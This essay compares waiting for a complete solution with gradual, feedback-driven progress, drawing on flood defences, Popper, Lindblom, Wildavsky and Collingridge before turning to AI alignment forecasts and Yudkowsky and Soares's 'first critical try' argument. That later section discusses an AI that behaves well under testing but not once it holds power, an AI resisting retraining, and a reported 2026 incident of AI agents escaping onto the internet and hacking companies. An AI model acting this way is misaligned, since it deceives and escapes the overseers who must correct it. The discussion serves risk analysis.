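# Waiting for a complete solution or making gradual progress with feedback

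## The choice between a complete solution and gradual progress

When a problem is hard, poorly understood and dangerous to get wrong, people can wait for a full solution or start with partial measures and correct them along the way. This choice comes up in public works and political reform, and it now divides people who work on artificial intelligence (AI). Hardly anyone defends either approach in its pure form, though critics often write as if their opponents did.

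Suppose engineers offer two plans to the council of a town on a river that floods. The first is to spend years surveying the river and the ground, design one barrier for the whole town, and finish it in fifteen years. The second is to raise the lowest stretch of bank this summer, put in a pump next year, and decide where to build next after seeing what happens at the next high water.

The fifteen-year plan needs a complete specification, which is a full and exact statement, made before acting, of what a system must do and must never do. For the barrier, that would include the highest water it must hold back and the neighbourhoods it must never push floodwater into. Starting this summer is incremental progress, which means acting in limited steps and using the results of each to choose the next. It depends on feedback, meaning information about errors that arrives after one step and in time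 to change the next.

Information is useful as feedback only if it comes early enough to change something. Most of the studies behind the Channel Tunnel ignored competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferry companies, and twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than they had predicted. The mistake became clear only when it was too late to build a cheaper tunnel.

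Waiting for a complete solution carries risk. Suppose the river has a one-in-fifty chance each year of a flood that would overrun the present banks. Over a fifteen-year wait, the chance of at least one such flood is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26 per cent. A council that votes for the single great barrier accepts this risk. The quick works also have drawbacks that are easy to miss. They use up money, fix the line that later walls will have to join, and may lead families to build behind a raised bank instead of on the hill. Some of these effects cannot be undone at an acceptable cost, so a series of small steps can commit a town as firmly as one large step.

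### Risk and deep uncertainty

The figure of 26 per cent is only as reliable as the one-in-fifty figure used to calculate it. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished three ways of arriving at such figures. The first is calculation, as when someone works out the chance of throwing a six from the shape of the die. The second is counting, as when an insurer estimates the chance of a building burning down from how often similar buildings burn. The third is judgement about a case unlike any other. Knight's example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, who can make an estimate but has no record of similar decisions to show how often such estimates turn out wrong.

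Knight used "risk" for situations where somebody can measure the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and "uncertainty" for situations like the manufacturer's, where nobody can. The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics' *Frank Hyneman Knight* explains that insurance gives a practical test, because people can insure against a loss if they can determine its probability. Knight did not think the line between the two was sharp, since no two buildings are exactly alike and few decisions are so novel that nothing compares with them.

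The town falls somewhere in between. It may have a century of river-level records, the kind of data an insurer would want. But if the climate is changing and farmers upstream have drained their meadows, past and future floods no longer belong to the same class, and the records are less useful for prediction than they seem.

Analysts of public policy have since widened the idea. Deep uncertainty means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or how to value them. The definition in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, also covers disagreement about how the system works. In the town, engineers might dispute whether a narrower channel would scour the riverbed or raise the water. The harbour merchants and the residents of the old quarter might agree on every fact about the river and still want different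 streets kept dry. Planners have to decide even in such situations, for which *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, which deals with planning under changing physical conditions and unpredictable social and economic development, offers no straightforward answer.

Deep uncertainty complicates both of the town's plans. Engineers cannot write a complete specification that covers a kind of flood nobody has thought of, and nobody can be sure that a step is as small as it looks.

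### When feedback corrects errors

Feedback corrects an error only if the error becomes visible in time, people can survive it, and someone acts on it.

Each of these can fail separately on the riverbank. Seepage during a moderate flood reveals a fault in the bank, but ten mild winters without seepage reveal very little about how the bank would hold up in a bad one, though the council may well take them as proof of success. If dangerous water comes only once in a generation, the town may have built every stretch to the same faulty design before a flood exposes the fault. The town can learn from a flooded cellar, but a breach at night, while everyone behind the wall is asleep, may leave few survivors to learn from it. And the council can't act on the surveyor's note about seepage if it has already spent the repair money on a new bridge.

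People can partly create these conditions, so whether a problem allows correction by trial depends on how they have prepared as well as on the problem itself. The town can bury gauges in the bank so that seepage shows early, or build a second line of defence so that a breach in the outer wall is survivable. It can also set aside money for repairs before anyone knows where they will be needed.

The argument about AI depends on the same conditions. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. It is difficult partly because developers train today's systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so they discover much of what a system will do by running it. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost all mental tasks.

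Gradual progress depends on people surviving their errors, noticing them and correcting them, and most of the disputes are about which of these conditions fails. Philosophers of gradual reform had in mind policies whose errors citizens can notice and reverse. People who argue that superintelligence allows only one attempt think nobody would survive the critical error. Others worry that a system might behave well whenever it is tested, so that its faults never show. Still others expect the faults to show but doubt that a company racing its competitors would stop to fix them.

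The comparison with the river is imperfect in one important respect, because the river rises whether or not the town builds anything, while much of the danger from AI comes from building it. A general halt would hold off that danger for as long as it lasted, but it would also forgo whatever good the AI would have done in the meantime. A halt by one company would achieve much less if the others carried on.

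### Three questions and several meanings of "perfect"

People who argue about whether to wait often treat three questions as one: whether to study before acting, whether to build before understanding, and how much confidence is enough.

Almost everyone would want the town to do some surveying before it pours concrete. They disagree about how long the study should last, and whether the engineers would learn more from building a trial bank on a quiet stretch of river than from another year of measuring.

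People can build something before they understand how it works, because they can test and measure a great deal without a theory. Dutch farmers kept water out with earthen dikes for centuries before anyone had a theory of how water moves through soil. Their rules of thumb mostly worked, but people drowned when the rules failed.

How confident people should be before acting depends on how much harm a failure would do. A sensible council might accept a one-in-ten chance that a pump breaks down but refuse a one-in-a-thousand chance that a barrier collapses onto a school.

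A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. A researcher may believe that people will learn to align advanced AI mainly by experimenting on real systems, without a deep theory of how they work, and still want development to stop until the experiments give far more assurance than they do today. Another may think such a theory is essential but see no harm in building weaker systems while theorists work on it. Calling one of them cautious and the other reckless would leave out their disagreement about whether a theory is needed.

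The word "perfect" is also ambiguous. A person accused of holding out for a perfect solution may want a complete theory, a proof, or only high confidence. A complete theory of flood banks would explain why banks of every kind hold or give way. A proof can be much narrower and concern a single design. In computing, *formal verification* means a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. If a proof about a flood barrier assumes that the soil survey is accurate, and it is not, the barrier can fall even though the proof remains valid. High confidence requires neither a complete theory nor a proof. Most airline passengers are highly confident in their flight because of the safety record of earlier flights.

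An objection to one of these demands may not apply to the others. Showing that a full theory of intelligence could take a century does not answer a critic who asked only that the chance of disaster be below one in a thousand. Even that demand may be very hard to meet. Airline passengers can judge their risk from millions of earlier flights, but the developers of the first superintelligence would be closer to the position of Knight's manufacturer, with no set of similar cases to count.

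### The pace of AI in late 2026

The time for making this choice may be short. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" by the end of 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could have only one of them. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ten days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, it shows that leading models can finish tasks that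 take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. If the trend continues, researchers who spend a year studying one model's faults will publish when the newest models can do tasks ten times as long, so errors would have to show up very quickly to be noticed in time.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined METR's "time horizon" as the time humans typically take on tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise doing the tasks. The 2026 update added much longer tasks, and most of its human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the horizon's doubling time changed by less than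 10 per cent in every version. However, a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The forecast relies most on different evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlighted that METR saw no bottleneck that would keep the pace from rising further. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several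 plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues converted the estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching that figure by November. Their simpler extrapolations now put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, and their main model, once fitted to the new figure, gives a median of February 2027. A model that was so wrong within three months is unreliable for exact dates. But it predicted slower progress than occurred, and several different methods point to 2027 or soon after.

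AI seems less capable in ordinary work than METR's chart suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the chart with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. A model with a horizon of a week may therefore not be able to do a week of an employee's work. These results do not show that progress is slow, and a large gap can close fast when ability doubles several times a year.

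METR's results suggest that models are strongest on work with answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and weaker on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models are improving here too. Faisal notes that the best result reached "borderline above the bar", where a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Alignment research needs a good deal of this kind of judgement, and errors in it can take longer to notice than a program crash. An evaluation that measures the wrong thing, for example, can mislead its users for months.

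## The case for small steps in politics and policy

In the 1940s and 1950s, political thinkers worked out the case for governments to proceed in small steps, a view political scientists call incrementalism. Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, thought that people who try to remake a whole society at once cannot learn from the result and end up silencing those who complain about it. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, thought that officials facing a complex problem lack the knowledge and mental capacity to proceed in any other way.

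### Popper on learning from mistakes

The rise of fascism in Austria and elsewhere prompted Popper to begin *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism*, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. In both books he compared two kinds of reformer, whom he called engineers because they design and repair institutions. A utopian engineer draws a blueprint of the ideal society and then tries to build it. A piecemeal engineer looks for the worst evils people suffer now and changes one institution at a time to reduce them, for example by setting up unemployment insurance or reforming the courts.

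Popper assumed that knowledge of society is fallible, so every reform will have unexpected effects. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he wrote that the piecemeal engineer goes step by step, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved". Reformers who don't write down their expectations beforehand can explain away any result, and will then learn little even from very small steps.

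Popper's next premise was that a very large reform changes too much at once for anyone to learn from it. Suppose a new government nationalises the banks, divides up the big farms and fixes the price of bread, all in one year, and the following winter there is no bread. The price may be so low that bakers have stopped baking, the new farmers may have no tools, or the banks may have stopped lending them money for seed. Three measures can be adopted or left out in eight combinations, and the government has seen the result of only one. If fixing the price of bread had been its only change, it could have compared that winter's bread supply with the previous winter's. Popper accepted that people can sometimes trace a large plan's failure to one of its parts, but said they do so using knowledge they had already gained elsewhere.

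The last premise is about power. *The Politics of Democracy*, an early review, quotes Popper as saying that a blueprint for a whole society "demands a strong centralized rule of a few". Rebuilding a society takes many years and hurts many people, who complain. Rulers who expect complaints and can't stop for each one learn to ignore or suppress them, and so also silence people who could have told them about real mistakes. In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper added that reason can show which means will serve an aim but can't prove that one ideal society is better than another. People with rival blueprints therefore can't settle their quarrel by argument and are likely to resort to force. Rulers must also keep the aim from changing while the work goes on, and they are likely to use force for that too.

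The first two premises are about knowledge and apply to any large change. The third is about how rulers tend to behave, and it has exceptions. Sweden, for example, moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on 3 September 1967, after four years of government preparation, and remained a democracy throughout. It had no gradual option, since a country can hardly switch a few roads at a time.

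Popper could have replied that Sweden changed one rule and left the rest of society alone. He never said that piecemeal reforms had to be small, and in a 1944 essay that became part of *The Poverty of Historicism*, he counted constitutional reform as piecemeal. He said that caution and readiness for surprises set the piecemeal engineer apart. He thought that reformers who set out to plan everything meet so many surprises that they end up improvising, and that they do it badly because they had not expected to. Counting large reforms as piecemeal makes his view easier to defend but less useful as a guide, because the argument then does not show how large a step people can take before they stop being able to learn from it.

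### Lindblom's two methods

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, described two ways for an official to make policy, using inflation as his example. In the "root" method, the official goes back to fundamentals each time, while in the "branch" method, the official starts from present policy and works outwards by small degrees.

Under the root method, the official first lists everything of value that inflation policy might affect, such as full employment, business profits, the safety of small savings and the avoidance of a stock market crash. The official must rank these and work out how much of one is worth how much of another, which requires finding out what members of society care about. The official then lists all possible policies, including abolishing markets and removing every public control. Finally, the official uses economic theory to predict how each policy would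 affect each value, and picks the policy with the highest total value.

The number of possible policy packages grows quickly with the number of instruments. If a government has ten instruments, such as income tax, interest rates and public spending, and can set each at five levels, it has 5¹⁰ possible packages, or nearly ten million. An official comparing them all would have to predict the effects of each one, including thousands that no country has ever tried.

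Using the branch method, the official aims to keep prices level, perhaps with an eye on employment, and admits to ignoring nearly everything else. The official thinks of a few options, most of them familiar from past disputes, such as a half-point rise in interest rates, a small tax increase or a cut in spending on roads, and looks up what happened after similar moves. One option would probably keep prices steadier than another but put more jobs at risk. In choosing between them, the official also decides how much unemployment to accept for steadier prices, without having ranked price stability and employment in general. A year later, the official looks at the results and repeats the process.

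Lindblom thought that nobody could carry out the root method on a complex problem. An official planning a "soil bank", a programme that pays farmers to take land out of production, would have to foresee how the change in farm incomes would affect migration to the cities, family ties, social security and city taxes. Lindblom also traced the programme's effects through crop prices abroad to relations with the Soviet Union. *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (Lindblom, 1961) made the same point about the American federal budget, which then came to about 70 billion dollars and filled 2,000 pages, with many thousands more pages of committee hearings. Lindblom doubted that any person or committee could know the budget well enough to make the thousands of comparisons a full review would require.

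Lindblom agreed that dividing up the work helps, but said that it extends the limit without removing it. Someone at the top still has to fit the parts together, the best places to divide the problem keep changing, and subordinates report the facts to their superiors in a way that suits themselves. Each group also comes to care more about its own part than the whole.

Even unlimited brainpower would not settle disagreements about values. One citizen wants lower taxes for their own sake, and another wants them only as a means to full employment. Without agreed values, the root method has no standard for a good policy. But people who disagree about aims can often agree on what to do. Lindblom mentioned a suggestion that Congress steadily supported extending old-age insurance because liberals wanted a stronger welfare system and conservatives hoped that unions would then press employers less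 for private pensions. He concluded that agreement on the policy itself was the only practical test of whether it was correct. This test is weak, because people can all agree on a policy that fails, and those it will hurt most may have no part in the agreement.

The branch method also needs much less theory. An official choosing between two slightly different procedures for juvenile courts may only need to look at what happened after earlier changes, whereas understanding how education, housing, jobs and policing together affect juvenile crime would require a theory of society that nobody has. Lindblom gave four reasons why a policy-maker who works this way avoids serious and lasting mistakes. Past steps show what further steps of the same kind will probably do. No single step has to solve the problem, so the policy-maker doesn't need to make predictions beyond anyone's knowledge. Each new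 step tests the predictions behind the previous one. Officials can also often correct a mistake fairly quickly.

Officials who look at so little will miss things, and Lindblom relied on other people to notice them. If the highways department ignores a town's water supply, the water authority or a residents' association will object. He wrote that almost every interest in the United States has such a "watchdog". Small steps also make it easier for the water authority to foresee what the highways department will do next and to repair any damage. He did not claim that every watchdog was strong enough. People who are poor, unorganised or not yet born tend to have weak ones or none. And if two agencies keep undoing each other's changes, repeated small steps may bring no improvement.

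Lindblom acknowledged that his method had other faults. It has no built-in protection for every important value, and officials who consider only policies close to the current one may overlook an excellent one further away. Under his method, he wrote, "policies will continue to be as foolish as they are wise". He still thought that it would, in many circumstances, handle complex problems better than any other available method, and that it was certainly better than a futile attempt to take everything into account.

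Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, finds that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive analysis "has stood the test of time well", although the school of thought he founded no longer exists as a distinct approach to policy-making. Bendor writes that the main parts of incrementalism, including searching near the present position and improving by repeated adjustment, are flourishing in computer science and operations research. But a computer searching for a good delivery route can discard a thousand bad ones with almost no harm, while a government that tries a bad pension rule has to compensate the pensioners it harmed. The success of these methods in computing is therefore good evidence that small adjustments can find good answers, but weaker evidence that a society can tolerate the mistakes made along the way.

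### Conditions for small steps

Lindblom's argument against the root method does not by itself show that small steps are the best alternative. Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, made this point in "Muddling Through: 'Science' or Inertia?" (1964). He said that small changes are enough only if present policy is broadly satisfactory, the problem stays much the same over time, and the means available for dealing with it also stay much the same.

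Dror accepted that Lindblom's method of small steps suited stable societies with familiar problems, but he thought that elsewhere it would give officials a respectable excuse for doing very little. If half the children in a district leave school unable to read, a policy that improves reading by one per cent a year will fail nearly all of them. If a new disease arrives, the record of how officials dealt with earlier diseases may mislead them. When a technique is new, such as the first vaccine of its kind, officials have no record of small past steps to consult.

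Lindblom answered the charge of slowness in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979), arguing that a quick series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than an occasional large one. A tax that rises by 5 per cent a year doubles in about fourteen years, and many governments go longer than that without a major tax reform. But speed does not help with Dror's other two conditions. If the problem is new, officials who take more steps each year still begin without a record to guide them, and they have less time to see the results of each step. *Assessing incrementalism* also lists reversibility among Lindblom's assumptions. Dror's three conditions do not cover reversibility, so a problem could meet all three even if a single wrong step would cause harm for decades.

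The sociologist Amitai Etzioni wanted to keep the small steps but guide them with a broader view. In "Mixed-Scanning" (1967), he imagined watching the world's weather by satellite. Examining the whole sky in detail, as the root method would require, would produce more data than anyone could use. Looking closely only where storms had formed before, as an incrementalist might, would miss a storm in a new place. Etzioni proposed using a wide-angle camera that captured little detail and a second camera to examine whatever looked suspicious in the first one's images.

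In politics, the wide view is for what Etzioni called fundamental decisions, which set the direction for many smaller ones. He pointed out that American defence spending jumped from about 5 per cent of national output in 1950 to about 10 per cent in 1951, and stayed near that level for the rest of the decade. The later budgets all followed from the decision to fight in Korea, but someone who studied only those budgets would see small yearly adjustments and conclude that policy was incremental. Without fundamental decisions, Etzioni thought, small steps might bring policy back to where it started. His objection leads to a wider dispute about whether reformers must know their goal before they begin.

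Etzioni's example undermines Lindblom's claim that democracies change policy almost entirely by small adjustments. It does less to show that mixed scanning would work, because people will point the second camera at the storm only if the wide camera picks up some sign of it, and under deep uncertainty they may not know what signs to look for. Mixed scanning still seems better than looking only near present policy, since even a crude survey of distant options will sometimes turn up something officials would otherwise miss.

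### Wildavsky on the dangers of too much safety

Popper and Lindblom were mostly concerned with reforms. Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, applied similar reasoning to dangerous technologies. His *Searching for Safety* (1988) begins with two approaches to risk, "trial and error, and trial without error" (quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay about him). Under trial without error, nobody may try a new thing until someone has shown it is harmless. Wildavsky thought this demand could make people less safe.

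He also considers what people go on using while they wait. Contemporary Thinkers gives his example of a ban on very slightly toxic chemicals or drugs that have a long record of use. People may know much less about the replacements. New products can also remove old dangers. Suppose a drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year but has a side effect that kills 50 a year, and discovering the side effect would take two years whether regulators studied the drug first or doctors prescribed it now. Waiting would prevent 100 deaths from the side effect but allow 2,000 that the drug would have prevented. Newspapers are likely to report deaths from the side effect, because doctors can name the victims, but nobody can identify the patients who died because the drug was unavailable.

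Wildavsky also contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, with resilience, which means being able to cope with and recover from dangers that nobody predicted. The two compete for money. A town can spend everything on a wall against one kind of flood, or keep some back for boats, trained crews and a reserve fund, which would also help in a fire or an epidemic. The wall is the better use of the money if the town has predicted correctly. Wildavsky thought that people usually predict badly and would be safer if they built up general wealth and skill.

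According to the publisher's summary of *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky held that resilience is usually the better strategy, but agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His disagreement with his critics is therefore about which dangers society should try to prevent.

Thalidomide is a hard case for Wildavsky. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. By the time the company withdrew it four years later, it had caused severe malformations in thousands of babies. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the drug regulator, had refused to approve it because she found the evidence of safety inadequate. Many countries learned from the error and tightened their rules, but the children could not recover from it. A defender of Wildavsky can fairly reply that one success for caution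 does not show that caution saves lives on the whole. Regulators also rarely demand a guarantee against harm before they allow any trial. They let companies test a drug on a few dozen volunteers, then a few hundred patients, and so on, which is itself a series of small steps.

Wildavsky also relied on markets for much of the correction. Rothenberg (1993), in *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety*, says Wildavsky based his case on pervasive uncertainty, the complexity of the economy and society, and the strengths of a competitive market in trial and error. Customers whose ladder breaks will buy from another company. This doesn't protect people downstream who are harmed by a chemical thirty years later, because they were never customers, and by then the company may no longer exist. For harms of that kind, someone other than the buyer has to look for the error and make the company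 stop.

### Trials that leave traces

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, doubted that planners could learn by trial and error. In "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973), they called the problems of public policy "wicked", meaning that they resist the methods engineers and mathematicians use to solve theirs. A chess player can try out a line of play in analysis and go back if it loses. Rittel and Webber gave the contrasting example of an urban freeway, which a city cannot build to see how it works and then easily remove. By the time the traffic figures come in, the city has demolished houses, and families and shops have moved. Rittel and Webber wrote that every attempt at a wicked problem counts because it leaves traces that nobody can undo.

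They also thought that an improvement at a low level could make things worse at a higher one. An office that computerises its paperwork may save money this year but then find it much harder to reorganise, because its computer systems are built around the old structure. Lindblom hoped that quick corrections would keep small mistakes small, but even a successful step can leave fewer choices for later corrections.

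Rittel and Webber argued that "wicked" problems such as poverty have no definitive statement. Someone who thinks that poverty comes from a lack of skills will collect figures on schools, while someone who blames the regional economy will collect figures on factories, so what people learn about the problem depends on the solution they have in mind. If they are right, nobody can work out a complete plan for ending poverty in advance, however long they study it.

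Rittel and Webber probably overstated how much every trial commits people. A city can run an experimental bus route on existing roads for six months and then cancel it. Some passengers will be annoyed, but most will soon be back where they started. A freeway, by contrast, is irreversible in the sense that nobody can undo it at an acceptable cost. The city may be able to choose which to try first.

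### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Birmingham, built his advice around that kind of choice. He argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they learn what harm it does only after they have come to depend on it, when changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the harm is hard to foresee because a technology's effects appear only as people build it into products, use it on a large scale and make it part of their economic and social lives. In 1900, for example, a city could have banned private cars with little disruption, but nobody could have described the suburbs, supermarkets and traffic deaths to come. By 1950 these effects were obvious, but many people could no longer get to work without a car.

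People can respond to the dilemma by trying to forecast better or by trying to keep technologies easy to change. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) thought that forecasts would remain poor and concentrated on the second approach. He argued that people usually make these decisions in "ignorance", which is worse than Knight's uncertainty because they lack even a list of the possible outcomes. He advised them to prefer decisions they can correct, choosing options whose errors will show up soon and cost little to fix, and which will still work tolerably if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

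Long lead times and large scale both make mistakes harder to correct. Suppose an electricity company orders one new power station every year, and each takes ten years to build. If engineers discover a design fault when the first station starts up, nine more of the same design are already under construction. If stations took two years to build, there would be only one. Collingridge's reasoning therefore favours small units that a company can build quickly, and a mixture of designs, so that a fault in one design does not affect every station.

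Following this advice can be expensive. Large power stations often produce cheaper electricity, and a company that gives up that saving to remain flexible may lose customers to one that does not. Economists have methods for working out how much it is worth paying to keep a choice open, but these need at least rough probabilities, which people in the state of ignorance Collingridge describes do not have. Telling which decisions will be easy to correct also takes some foresight. Few of the first car buyers would have guessed that cities would spread out to suit cars.

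Being able to change a technology also doesn't guarantee being able to undo its effects. In the 1920s, refrigerators contained toxic gases such as sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. Around 1930 chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons, which do not burn and are almost harmless to breathe. Any test of the time would have shown, correctly, that they were safer in the home. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, and industry found substitutes faster than many had expected, so by Collingridge's standard this was a fairly correctable technology. But the gases stay in the air for decades, and scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover until the 2060s.

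## The case that superintelligence allows only one attempt

People damaged the ozone layer by accident, but they survived to notice the damage and restrict the gases that caused it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the thinning ozone layer as an example of a global danger that humanity can endure. He was more concerned with existential risks, which he defined as those whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its prospects.

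People have learned to deal with epidemics, car crashes and reactor accidents because these have happened many times, and each time most of humanity survived to take precautions against the next. Bostrom argued that people can't handle existential risks this way, because they would have no chance to learn from the first disaster. They would have to foresee new kinds of threat, act decisively to prevent them, and accept the economic and moral sacrifices involved. One of his examples was a superintelligence that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating machine and kills the person who asked.

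Having only one attempt rules out learning from the disaster itself, but people may still learn from smaller accidents or from calculation. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not test this on a small scale, so they calculated that the reaction would die out. Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time. Wildavsky could have accepted much of this, since he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

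### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, made a more detailed argument about AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They set out its main step in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement. "Before" is the period when no AI is able to kill everyone or to resist attempts to align it. "After" begins when one is. Their argument has four premises:

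1. Developers must align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone or to stop people from changing it.
2. The alignment must still hold afterwards, when the AI could kill everyone if it preferred to.
3. The conditions before and after differ in ways that no safe test can reproduce.
4. If the alignment fails afterwards, nobody will be able to correct it.

If all four are true, developers will eventually have to rely on an alignment method they have never tested in the conditions where it has to work. People in the field call this the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI system's failure would be fatal and nobody could correct it.

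Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the third premise with a co-worker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. To see whether he would abuse his power, you first make him mock dictator of your town. But the townspeople are watching, and they can still beat him up and refuse him the real job. He also can't order the army to intimidate parliament. An honest Bob and a patient crook would both behave well in the town, so you can't tell from his good behaviour there which one he is.

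Researchers could try to make the test more realistic by tricking an AI into thinking it has a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI researchers can fool is weaker than the one they need to worry about. An AI that has been told about a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built it and understands it in detail. Researchers might instead study the AI's internal workings to predict what it would do with real power, but they would then depend on a theory of how its mind works that nobody could have tested on an AI with real power. If the AI went on to design smarter successors, the theory would have to hold for their minds too.

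The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also includes a story in which aliens offer humanity great wealth for making a delivery to a distant planet at close to the speed of light, but will destroy the Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists have just discovered Newton's mechanics, which has passed every test they can think of but breaks down at such speeds. Almost the only warning is that Mercury's orbit drifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than the theory predicts. A regulator would have to refuse permission because of that discrepancy. The story shows that a great deal of evidence can fail to cover a new situation, but not how often this happens. Engineers also used Newton's mechanics to get spacecraft to Neptune, much further than Newton could test it. There is a separate dispute about whether lessons about weaker AI would carry over as well to superintelligence.

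This division places the AI incidents of 2026 in the earlier period. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* how AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and began hacking other companies in July. Investigators could study what had gone wrong, which would have been impossible if the agents had been able to kill everyone and had done so.

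### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

In May 2026 Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), an essay about earlier projects that people could not repeat or repair. His first example is Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976. The lander could receive new software by radio, so engineers could fix some faults from Earth. By 1982 its batteries were wearing out, and that November engineers sent it new instructions for charging them. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, explains that these instructions overwrote the data that kept the lander's main antenna pointing at Earth. Yudkowsky says the antenna pointed at an orbiter, but controllers had switched that orbiter off two years earlier.

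The lander had safeguards against losing contact, but they all came to depend on that antenna. One of its two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through the main antenna. In January 1982 engineers had programmed the lander to start transmitting on its own after about two months without contact from Earth. This would have helped if the second receiver had failed, but the lander could transmit only through the antenna that now pointed the wrong way. Engineers tried for four months to regain contact before giving up.

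Yudkowsky argues that the radio link let engineers repair some faults, but the lander was still out of reach, so once the link itself failed they could repair nothing. A plan to retrain a misaligned AI has a similar weakness, since one possible fault is that the AI resists retraining. Viking 1 is an odd example of a failed project, though, because it landed safely at NASA's first attempt and lasted more than six years. The specifications called for at least 90 days of data, according to a NASA history on Solar Views.

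Mars Observer is a better example. NASA lost contact with it in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) considered about 60 possible causes and found no conclusive evidence for any of them. The board thought it most likely that oxidiser had leaked through valves during the eleven-month flight and mixed with fuel in the pipes when the spacecraft pressurised its tanks. Yudkowsky says the explosion happened when the engine restarted, but JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* shows that the main engines were not due to fire for another three days.

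The official account supports his argument better than his own version does. According to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994), managers originally planned to pressurise the tanks five days after launch, but postponed this until the spacecraft reached Mars because other spacecraft had had problems after pressurising early. Valves meant to work for five days near Earth then had to work for eleven months on the way to a much colder place. A lesson from earlier missions may therefore have helped to destroy this one. The board also criticised the project for relying too heavily on equipment and procedures from satellites with fundamentally different missions.

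But NASA could try again, and in 1996 it launched another Mars orbiter with several of the same instruments. Yudkowsky accepts that Mars Observer was a single attempt for the people who had staked their careers on it, but not for humanity.

His third example is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building in 1929 with the lessons of the First World War in mind. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes because they expected the forest to slow an invader long enough for them to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army got through faster than expected, and it was too late to extend the line. France signed an armistice within about six weeks. It was freed four years later because other countries had kept fighting, but nobody would be left to do that if a superintelligence killed everyone.

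### What "one attempt" means

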